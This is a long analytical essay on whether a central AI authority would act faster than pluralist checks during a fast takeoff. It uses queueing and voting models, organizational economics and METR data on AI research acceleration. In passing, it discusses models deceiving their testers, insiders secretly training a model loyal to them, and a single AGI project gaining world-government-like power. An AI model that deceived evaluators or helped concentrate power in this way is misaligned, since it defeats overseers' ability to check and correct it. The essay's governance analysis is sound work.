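# Whether centralized AI authorities would respond faster than pluralist checks

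## Why would fast AI progress call for a central authority?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have long disagreed about who should have the power to stop a dangerous system. Some want a central authority, a single body that can give binding orders without the consent of others. Examples include a state agency that can shut down a data center, a single national AI project, or an international agency with real powers. Others would rather rely on pluralist checks, the many separate actors who can each notice, publicize or restrain what an AI developer does. These include rival firms, courts, legislatures, auditors, researchers, the press and users. Most real arrangements mix the two, so the dispute is largely about who should have the final say.

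The case for a central authority relies on AI progressing quickly, especially during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to far beyond it (superintelligence). A takeoff is called fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years.

People who expect a fast takeoff usually have in mind a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement (RSI). Once AI systems do much of AI research, the next model should arrive sooner and do more of the research, so the one after that should arrive sooner still. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor.

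A made-up example shows why opinions differ so widely. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The fifth generation would take about three weeks, and the entire infinite series would fit inside two years. Now suppose that some step, perhaps the training run (the computation that produces a model), always takes at least two months. The gaps between generations would then shrink to two months and stay there. That is still very fast by the standards of most industries, but it gives a regulator a predictable interval to plan around. Nobody knows whether AI research has a minimum like this, or how short it is.

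### The argument from speed

The reasoning from fast takeoff to central authority has four steps.

1. In a fast takeoff, a grave danger may arrive within weeks.
2. Many separate actors decide slowly, because they have to notice the danger, argue about it and agree.
3. One actor with binding powers decides quickly.
4. So power over the most capable AI systems should be centralized before takeoff begins.

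The claim under test is premise 3, that one actor decides quickly. The head of an agency can make up her mind faster than a committee can, but the agency's speed also depends on the many people under her. Before she can sign an order, someone has to spot the problem, someone else has to believe the report, and the report has to reach her. After she signs, others have to carry out the order, and someone has to tell her if it was wrong.

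The rest of the argument has weaknesses too. Premise 2 holds for treaties and statutes, which need agreement, but it is much less clear that it holds for a researcher who publishes a warning or a firm that withdraws its own model, since neither has to ask anyone. The premises also don't establish the conclusion on their own, because the gain in speed has to outweigh the disadvantages of centralization. The disadvantage critics fear most is capture, the use of a public authority's powers for the benefit of a firm, a faction or a ruler.

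### Who argues for centralization

The best-known philosophical case for a central authority is Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, as nuclear weapons might have done if they had been easy to make from common materials. He argues that present institutions would fail in such a world, because states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns or solve problems that need every state to cooperate. In his view, survival would require policing good enough to catch people before they act and global governance strong enough to bind states. He considers this one weighty reason for such powers, to be balanced against the danger of tyranny, but does not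 say that the world should build them now.

Speed matters in Bostrom's argument because an officer has to intervene after someone starts preparing a catastrophic act and before they carry it out. But the argument depends more on coverage than on speed, since a single gap is enough to let someone use a technology that could destroy civilization. A fairly slow authority that reaches everyone might serve his purpose better than a fast one with gaps in its jurisdiction.

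A second group of proposals would have a single project build AGI. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes where this could lead. Whoever runs the first AGI project decides whose instructions and values its systems follow. If a large intelligence explosion comes next, the project could gain so great an advantage that it becomes a de facto world government, unless other actors check it quickly. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and seize it. The note argues that this prospect is a reason to prefer a project that governments lead, that several democracies share, and that runs under an interim agreement with an expiry date. It presents these as weakly held views about one scenario and does not claim that such a project is best overall.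 Its reasons for government control are mainly about legitimacy, since companies did not design their boards to hold political power. Those reasons don't show that the governing coalition could reach a decision within a week, and weighted voting among several states seems unlikely to make it fast.

The third proposal is an agreement to halt. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. Some developers accept part of the reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads, Tom's Hardware reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind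 and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Each firm wants to know that the others have stopped, and an authority with binding powers to inspect them could confirm this. That is a good argument for such an authority, but it supports premise 3 only if the authority is also quick.

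### Who doubts it

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found the overall effect of centralization very unclear. Their best guess was that it is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power.

They give arguments about speed both for and against a single project. It could pool all Western computing power and build AGI sooner, which might give the United States a longer lead over China and so more room to pause at the critical moment. But they expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and they think China might centralize in response. They also argue that if a government creates the project to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to stop when stopping matters most, even with a comfortable lead. So a central authority could have the legal power to halt a training run but be less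 willing than any other body to use it.

Hadshar and Davidson also consider what is lost when competing developers merge. Competitors have both the expertise and the motive to examine one another's systems and expose malpractice. After a merger, fewer outsiders can tell when something has gone wrong, including when insiders have secretly trained a model to be loyal to them. A well-designed merged project could build in checks and sell wide access to its models, but its leaders could reverse those policies, whereas competitors scrutinize one another because they need to survive.

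The two writers list several replies that defenders of a single project could make. Regulation of many rival firms may fail. A single project may be easier to protect from theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who thinks the risk from misaligned AI is well above the writers' own estimate of under 10% might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. The writers give no evidence for their expectation about bureaucracy, so their note casts doubt on premise 3 but doesn't refute it.

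Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, come closer to contradicting the premise that a central authority would act faster. They used the history of other international regimes to ask whether AI needs one central international organization. They counted efficiency and political power as advantages. The disadvantages were the risk of creating a slow and brittle institution and the difficulty of writing strict rules that states will still sign up to. They add that much depends on design, and that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could do good. Most international organizations need their members' consent for anything important, so their record is stronger evidence against a treaty organization than against a national agency whose director can sign an order alone.

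### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

Premise 1, that danger may arrive within weeks, is partly a claim about the pace of AI progress, which researchers try to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and grades each task by how long it takes a human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a set rate, usually 50% or, more strictly, 80%. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on a revised set of tasks, compared with every 109 days on the old set.

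The newest reading is from November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart for METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, citing The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year. The doubling time, about 110 days, is close to METR's January figure for the old tasks, though the comparison is rough because the task sets differ. An intelligence explosion ought to appear as a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, and these readings do not show that.

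A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, as quoted in The Indian Express, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the team's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less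 than a year away.

There are good reasons to be more cautious than that. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Lorica points out. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore come from catching up with its rivals. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, yet measured progress only doubled. People may overrate their tools, or writing code faster may do little about other things that delay research, such as waiting for experiments to run.

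In *Research acceleration*, a November update, OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Using a stricter standard, Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far shorter than benchmark trends would suggest. Both findings can be right, because agents now sometimes succeed at long tasks and still often fail at short ones. Those failures would matter a great deal to a lab that wanted to hand its research over to AI.

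The models also do not yet do well where no one can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A self-sustaining loop would need the judgment to choose what to work on next.

On this evidence, planners should take seriously the possibility of a takeoff measured in weeks, though no one has yet observed anything like it. One developer seems to have made two years of progress in one, and even at that pace outside scrutiny struggled to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early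 warning threshold. METR published that judgment sixteen weeks later, on November 5, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. METR had no power to order anything and saw only what the company chose to share. A state agency could have demanded the rest, but its staff would still have needed time to read it.

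## What does it mean to respond faster?

Even a government with the power to order a shutdown would have needed a judgment like METR's before it had a reason to act. After a sixteen-week wait, it would hardly have mattered whether an official took an hour or a day to sign the order.

Response time is the time from the start of a danger to its containment. It has four stages, and a fifth follows them:

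1. Detection: someone notices and records that something is wrong.
2. Reporting: the news reaches a person or body able to act on it.
3. Decision: that person or body chooses what to do.
4. Execution: people carry out the decision and contain the danger.
5. Correction: people find out what the response got wrong and fix it.

China's Emergency Response Law, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats as a foundation for handling AI disasters, divides the work differently, into four phases: preparing for an emergency, watching for signs of one, rescuing people, and rebuilding afterwards. Preparation comes before the clock starts, but it can shorten everything afterwards. For example, a pre-set trigger cuts the decision stage to almost nothing, because a condition fixed in advance starts a defined action without a new decision.

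### Fast at one stage, slow at another

Public health has data on how long each stage of a response takes. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to establish the dates of milestones in 41 public health events, most of them disease outbreaks. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities, and seven more to complete a set of early actions, such as sending investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory.

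The countries met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. They met all three in only 27%. The median times for four kinds of outbreak explain much of the gap:

| Type of outbreak | Days to detect | Days to complete early response |
|---|---|---|
| Spread by insects and other carriers | 38 | 4 |
| Vaccine-preventable | 16 | 31 |
| Foodborne or waterborne | 1 | 17 |
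| Viral haemorrhagic fever | 6 | 3 |

A leader who decided instantly would have saved a few days out of roughly forty for an insect-borne disease, and better detection would have saved almost no time for a foodborne outbreak.

Detection and response were also delayed at different levels. Of the 41 causes of slow detection that officials named, 61% were in clinics and communities, most often because health workers did not suspect the disease, and only 7% were at the national level. National bodies mattered more in the response, where they accounted for 34% of the causes of delay but also 45% of the factors that helped, including the quick release of resources. A stronger central authority might therefore have sped up the response but done little for detection.

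The countries chose which events to include in these figures, officials reviewed their own work, and some categories have only five events. The 7-1-7 clock also stops when the early actions are complete, so it does not time containment or the correction of mistakes.

A response can be slow at more than one stage. In the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, health workers misdiagnosed the disease for months, and coordinated responses did not start immediately even after they identified it, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Ebola spread to neighboring countries and killed more than 11,000 people.

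### Stopping, building and reversing

How long execution takes depends on the task. Stopping something can take a single act, such as cutting off access to a model or halting a training run, if the person who wants to stop it controls the computers. Building something, such as a software patch or a new safeguard, usually takes many steps. Similarly, in the outbreak data, officials started at least one of the seven early actions within a day of notification in 80% of events, but the median time to finish all seven was eight days.

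Reversing a mistake requires someone to notice it and someone with the power to undo it. If only the body that gave an order can lift it, everyone harmed by a wrong order has to wait for that body to change its mind. Some acts can't be undone. A developer that withdraws a harmless model by mistake can restore it the next day, but a developer that publishes open weights, model parameters that anyone can copy and run, cannot recall them. Speed is therefore most valuable for stops that are easy to undo, while delay can protect people before an irreversible release.

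### When one can act and when all must agree

A simple model shows how the number of actors affects speed. Suppose five independent actors could each stop a danger. Each has the same chance of acting on any given day, and each would take ten days on average. (Statisticians call this an exponentially distributed wait.)

If any one of the five actors can act alone, the response takes as long as the shortest of their five waits. That averages two days, a fifth of the 10-day average for a single actor. If all five have to agree, the response takes as long as the longest wait. The first actor agrees after two days on average, the second takes another 10/4 = 2.5 days, the third another 3.3, the fourth another 5 and the last another 10, for a total of about 22.8 days. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023), a paper about getting agents to act in the right order when messages arrive after random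 delays, contains the general proof. On average, the first of *n* actors takes 1/*n* of the average individual wait, and the last takes the average individual wait multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*.

Many decisions need agreement from only some of the actors. *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018), a paper on calculations spread over many machines, gives the formula for these cases. Three of the five will have acted after about 7.8 days, and four after about 12.8.

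A central authority that is only as fast as each individual actor would average ten days. That is eight days slower than a system in which anyone can act, about two days slower than a majority, and almost thirteen days faster than unanimity. To beat a system in which anyone can act, the authority would have to average less than two days, more than five times as fast as each actor. To beat a majority, it would have to take about a fifth less time than each actor. It could take twice as long as each actor and still beat unanimity.

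These are averages, and luck affects who acts first in any single emergency. A central authority as quick as each of the five would still act before all of them one time in six.

The gap between the first action and full agreement grows with the number of actors. With twenty, the first acts after half a day on average, and all twenty have agreed after about 36 days. The gap also grows when some actors are slower than others. Suppose one firm averages two days and four public bodies average a hundred each. The first of the five acts after about 1.9 days on average, so the slow bodies don't delay the response when any actor can act alone. If all five must agree, the average is more than 200 days.

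The model assumes exponential waits, so an actor that has not yet acted is no closer to acting on day nine than on day one. This is a poor description of a legislature with a fixed calendar. The advantage of having many actors comes from variation in how long they take. If each took exactly ten days, they would all act on the same day, and the number of actors would make no difference.

The two-day figure applies only if one actor can contain the danger alone. If five firms are each training a dangerous model, all five have to stop, so the response takes as long as the slowest firm, even though no one holds a vote. One authority with power over all five could then be much faster. Many pluralist checks can't contain a danger themselves. A journalist who exposes a dangerous model ends the detection stage for everyone else, but someone still has to switch the model off. Treaties and statutes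 are closer to requiring unanimity because they have veto points, which are actors who can block a decision by refusing.

### The price of letting anyone act

Computer engineers use both halves of this model. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on large web services, describes a system in which one request in a hundred to any server takes a second or more. A task that must wait for replies from 100 such servers takes a second or more 63% of the time. One remedy is to send a late request to a second server and use whichever reply arrives first. In a Google test that read 1,000 stored values, 99.9% of the tasks finished within 74 milliseconds with this remedy, compared with 1,800 without it, and it added only 2% more requests.

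A duplicate request for stored data does almost no harm, but a mistaken order to shut down a model may do a great deal. Letting more people give such orders produces more mistakes. If each of five actors wrongly stops a safe system once a year, it will be wrongly stopped five times a year.

Suppose that on a given occasion each actor has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong and a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the four arrangements compare as follows. The waits are for cases where every actor eventually recognizes the danger.

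| Who has to act | Average wait | False alarm when nothing is wrong | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 2 days | 41% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 7.8 days | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| All five | 22.8 days | 0.001% | 67% |
| One central authority | 10 days | 10% | 20% |

With these made-up numbers, the majority is faster than the central authority and makes fewer errors of both kinds. That assumes the vote takes no time. If organizing it takes more than about two days, the majority is no longer faster. A central authority might also make fewer errors than each of the others, for instance by pooling their reports.

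The best arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, analyzed how much consensus a committee should require when it can accept bad projects or reject good ones and evaluation is costly. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considered the case in which responding does little harm and missing a danger is catastrophic. A good system will then give frequent false alarms, just as a good smoke detector sometimes goes off because of burnt toast. If a one-day pause costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand, even though nearly all pauses ordered at odds close to that would turn out to be unnecessary. This reasoning supports letting many actors order a brief pause, but it gives much less support to letting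 them order a year-long halt, which is expensive. Better information reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people make too many mistakes when any one of them can act for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't, but one person who thought it harmless was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

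In one model, several people each estimate the value of an action and act if their estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but have independent random errors. If the true value is negative and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but its highest estimate tends to overshoot the true value by more, and that estimate determines whether anyone acts.

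The curse can lead to both harmful action and harmful inaction on AI. Several developers might each consider publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and the one that most underestimates the danger would go first. If a halt requires every government's agreement, a single government that wrongly thinks it unnecessary can prevent it, much as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for actions people can undo, though they may still waste resources or end up in a tug-of-war. Their analysis also assumes that everyone wants the common good, but a firm that could order its rival's model offline would have a competitive motive to raise an alarm.

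The three philosophers propose a "principle of conformity," under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this, some of which take longer than others.

The most obvious approach is to share data and arguments before anyone acts. This can be slow, people may still disagree at the end, and sharing may be dangerous if the information is itself hazardous. A second approach needs no discussion. Each person asks what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, and therefore demands stronger evidence before going ahead. In one version of the paper's model, the estimated value has to exceed 0.54 of a standard error for two people, and a full standard error for four. The paper doubts that real people could make such calculations reliably.

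The last approach is for each person to keep their own opinion but defer to the group, or to one of its members, when deciding what to do. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." The group can follow existing laws or hold a majority vote, which did almost as well as perfect knowledge in the five-person model. If there is no time to vote, each person can try to guess the result. American microbiologists used collective restraint in 1974, when they agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

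A group can also remove the curse by letting one member decide for everyone. The paper's example is a rule that the tallest person chooses. A central authority does the same on a larger scale, which is a real argument for it. But then nobody else's judgment protects the group from the decision-maker's errors. A national authority also doesn't remove the curse between countries, since the government that most favors a risky project can still allow it.

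One objection to the principle is that it might have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The paper replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported him. It also suggests that other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone in the past. The objection is strongest for warnings, because if a researcher publishes a false warning about a model, others can check it before anyone shuts the model down.

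### When the actors share a source

Much of the five actors' advantage so far depends on their being independent. Suppose instead that all five learn of a danger from the same report, which takes eight days on average to arrive, and that each then needs another two days on average to act. On average, the first acts after 8.4 days and the last after about 12.6. A central authority that waits for the same report and then takes two days to act needs ten. Having five actors now saves 1.6 days, down from eight.

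Actors who rely on the same source tend to make the same errors. If all five actors trust a test that misses 20% of dangers, they all miss the same 20%, and neither a majority vote nor a right to act alone helps. False alarms also don't multiply as they would with separate tests, because one faulty test misleads everyone at once. In the extreme case, five actors with the same information and the same way of judging it are as likely to err as a single authority.

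The works that recommend using several actors or machines acknowledge this limit. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. *The Tail at Scale* says that sending a second request helps only when the cause of a delay does not tend to affect several servers at once.

Independence is hard to judge from a list of organizations. A regulator, a court and a newspaper that relied on METR's review of Anthropic would share its blind spots. They would be better checks on one another if one ran its own tests, another collected complaints from users and a third heard from employees. A state agency that could demand a developer's records would add a source that the others lack, and would speed them up too if it shared what it found.

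## When does a hierarchy process information faster than a network?

An agency that can demand a developer's records still has to get them to someone who can evaluate them. A government can send the information to those with the authority to act on it, or let the people who already have it decide. Economists have compared the two arrangements since the 1940s, and psychologists have tested both in laboratory experiments.

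### Knowledge that travels badly

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, compared an economy run by one planning board with one run by many separate firms. He argued that no board could hold the facts it needed, because they exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces scattered among many people.

Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge of general rules, although someone still has to choose the experts. But the people on the spot are the ones who know the particular circumstances. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and anyone who knows of a machine standing idle. Facts like these soon go out of date. They are also hard to summarize, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision.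 Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting quickly to change, so he wanted the people who see a change directly to make the final decisions about it.

Responding to an AI emergency would require both scientific and local knowledge. A central panel might be best at judging whether a model's strange behavior means that it is deceiving its testers, which is close to a scientific question. But the panel might not know local facts, such as which computers are running the model, who has the password and which hospitals depend on the service, so it could judge the danger correctly and still order the wrong machines shut off.

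Hayek's case for decentralization also relied on prices, and this part fits AI less well. In a market, people making local decisions can learn what they need to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and tin users economize, though few of them know why. No price rises when a laboratory's new model becomes dangerous to outsiders, so rival firms, courts and users have to find out some other way. The relevant knowledge is also less scattered than in Hayek's economy. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, so a central authority has few places to look.

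### Dividing up the reading

A hierarchy can be very fast when its information can be summarized without losing what matters. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity. He measured efficiency by the number of processors and the delay between receiving information and implementing a decision. *Efficient Parallel Addition*, which answers two questions that an earlier version of his work left open, describes the managers' task as adding numbers.

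Suppose 1,024 reports arrive at once, each containing one number, and the head of an agency needs the total. One person who adds one number per step needs 1,024 steps. If 32 people share the work, each adds up 32 reports, which takes 32 steps because they all work at the same time. They then combine their subtotals in pairs, which leaves 16 subtotals after one step, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Combining takes five steps, so the whole job takes 37.

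The delay for *N* reports and *P* people is *N*/*P* + log₂ *P* when *P* is a power of two and the reports divide evenly among the people. Adding people reduces the first term but slowly increases the second.

| People | Steps to add up their own reports | Steps to combine subtotals | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 256 | 2 | 258 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| 128 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
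| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The first 31 extra people save 987 steps, and the next 480 save only 26. Doubling the staff again, to 1,024, saves nothing.

The speed comes from working in parallel, not from the head's right to give orders. The result also depends on reports that can be added together, because a subtotal takes no longer to read than a single report and leaves out nothing the head needs. Warnings about an AI system rarely add up this way, because one odd log entry may matter more than a thousand ordinary ones. If each summary took ten steps to absorb instead of one, the 32 people would need 82 steps. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that Radner also assumed a fixed problem whose data all arrive at once. In an emergency, new reports would keep arriving while the staff were still summarizing the old ones.

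### The queue at the top

Staff can do nearly all the reading, but if the law allows only the director to sign an order, every case must still go through her. This is an information bottleneck, where reports pile up because a few people must read them all before anyone may act.

Delays in a queue like this rise sharply as arrivals approach the director's capacity. Suppose she can decide ten cases a day on average, and cases arrive at random. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average time from a case's arrival to her decision is 1/(10 − *a*) days, where *a* is the average number of cases arriving per day. That average is a fifth of a day with five arrivals a day, a full day with nine, and ten days with 9.9. If more than ten cases arrive per day, the backlog keeps growing.

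A single decision-maker who handled one crisis in an afternoon might take weeks to make the same decision during a fast takeoff, because many alarms could arrive together. Hiring more analysts would not help, and might hurt if they sent her more cases. She could let deputies decide some cases alone, or set triggers in advance that handle some cases automatically. Both remedies speed up the response by reducing her role when a case arises, which makes the system less centralized at that point.

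### Experiments with small groups

Psychologists have tested whether groups do better when everything passes through one person. The best-known experiments began with Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, the doctoral thesis behind an article he published in 1951. He seated five students at a round table with partitions between them, so that they could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. By blocking some of the slots he created four networks:

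- In the circle, each student could write to two neighbors.
- In the chain, the five formed a line.
- In the Y, three branches met at one student.
- In the wheel, four students could write only to a fifth at the hub.

Each student received a card with five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group finished when everyone knew which one it was. Leavitt ran five groups in each network, 100 students in all, and each group solved 15 problems.

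He first calculated that perfect players could solve the problem with eight messages in any of the networks, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. But the wheel needs five units of time, because the hub has to write to the other four students one after another. The circle can finish in three units if the players send more than eight messages.

The saving is larger in bigger groups. Leavitt described a method in which people swap everything they know in pairs, so that eight people all have the answer after three rounds. With this method, 1,024 people would need ten rounds and 10,240 messages. A hierarchy in which each person can deal with only one other person per round would need ten rounds to collect the information and ten more to send the answer back down, but only 2,046 messages. If everyone has to know the answer, a well-organized network can be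 twice as fast as a hierarchy.

Leavitt's real students were less well organized. The circle groups sent many messages, behaved erratically and had no leader. The wheel groups were steadier, sent few messages and had a definite leader, though most of their members enjoyed the work less. Marvin Shaw's 1964 review of such research found that centralized networks tended to be faster on simple tasks and decentralized ones on complex tasks. This is probably because one person at a hub can easily compare five cards, but a complex task can overload that person while everyone else waits.

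A later experiment with 1,620 people complicates this rule. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* argues that a central core can help when a group has to search for new solutions. The core keeps people at the edges from sharing information directly, which protects them from harmful influence on one another and preserves the independence that makes several judgments better than one.

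*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* describes the laboratory set-up as a prototype of situations in government and business, without their complexities, some of which matter a great deal here. Leavitt's students did not have to detect a problem. They knew from the start that there was one and what a solution would look like, and they had 15 similar problems to practice on. The finding about simple tasks therefore applies best to execution, such as cutting off access to a model once everyone agrees that it is dangerous. Working out whether it is dangerous is a complex task, and the evidence on complex tasks mostly favors a network.

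### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, her best choice is to approve what he proposes. He then has real authority, though she keeps formal authority. She has less time to check each proposal when she has too many subordinates or when decisions are urgent.

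Their model of urgency shows how this happens. A subordinate proposes an action that yields benefits until a known date. His superior can approve it at once or look for something better, but she loses a day of benefits for each day she looks. Suppose his proposal is worth, on average, 80% as much to her as the best option, and she has a 20% chance each day of finding the best option herself. For simplicity, suppose also that this chance stays constant and she doesn't discount the future.

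With 20 days left, she gives up 0.8 of a day's full benefit by looking for another day. In return, she gets a 20% chance of gaining an extra 0.2 a day for 20 days, which is also worth 0.8 on average. If 60 days are left, she should therefore look for up to 40 days before approving his proposal. If fewer than 20 are left, she should approve it without checking.

A central authority may decide quickly in an emergency because it has stopped checking the advice it receives. A director with three days to act will probably sign what her staff have drafted, and the staff may have relied on the developer's engineers. The developer would then have real authority over its own shutdown.

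The power to overrule can also reduce the flow of information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's does better to withhold what he knows, because a well-informed superior would overrule him. He shares more when he is independent. A firm that fears a shutdown has the same motive to stay quiet. An agency could compel it to disclose its records, which the model leaves out, but the agency would have to know what to ask for.

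*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines when a decision-maker should hand a decision to a better-informed agent instead of asking the agent for advice. Dessein found that delegating is better unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

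Suppose the right length for a pause in training could be anything from 0 to 100 days, with every length equally likely. An engineer knows the right length but always prefers a pause ten days shorter. If the authority lets him choose, the pause is at most ten days too short. If it asks him for the right length and sets the pause itself, he has a reason to understate the length, so the authority cannot simply trust his answer.

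In the standard model of this kind of talk, he can credibly tell the authority only whether the right length is above or below 70 days. The authority then orders 85 days or 35 days. (If the right length is exactly 70 days, he wants 60, which is equally far from both orders.) These orders miss the right length by 14.5 days on average, so the authority would do better to let him choose, which would make the pause only 10 days too short. But if he wanted a pause 40 days too short, he could tell the authority nothing credible, and it would do better on average to order 50 days without asking him.

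The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer, which loses money during a pause. Under Dessein's condition, this is a reason not to let them decide whether to pause. An authority could more safely delegate that decision to inspectors it stations inside the laboratory, who see much of what the engineers see and gain nothing from a release.

Other researchers have qualified Dessein's result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that, for some degrees of disagreement, a minister does better by having a junior official report through a senior one with the opposite bias than by delegating. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that a decision-maker who can limit the precision of an expert's information does better to keep control than to delegate. In an emergency, however, passing reports through another official takes time, and less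 precise information makes diagnosis harder. Leaders may also delegate too little in practice. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep control.

### When separate actors can coordinate

The usual argument against delegation is that separate decisions may clash. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) tests this argument with a model of a company with two divisions. Each division's manager knows his own market and cares most about his own profits. Each decision has to suit local conditions and fit with the other division's decision. Either both managers report to a headquarters that decides for them, or they talk to each other and then decide separately.

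Letting managers decide for themselves can be better than having headquarters decide, even when coordination is extremely important, provided that the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned. As coordination becomes more important, managers expect headquarters to enforce a compromise, so they exaggerate their own needs and headquarters learns less from them. Managers who decide for themselves instead become more willing to listen to each other, because a failure to coordinate would hurt them both more. Headquarters always receives better information than the managers give each other, but this advantage shrinks toward zero as coordination becomes more important.

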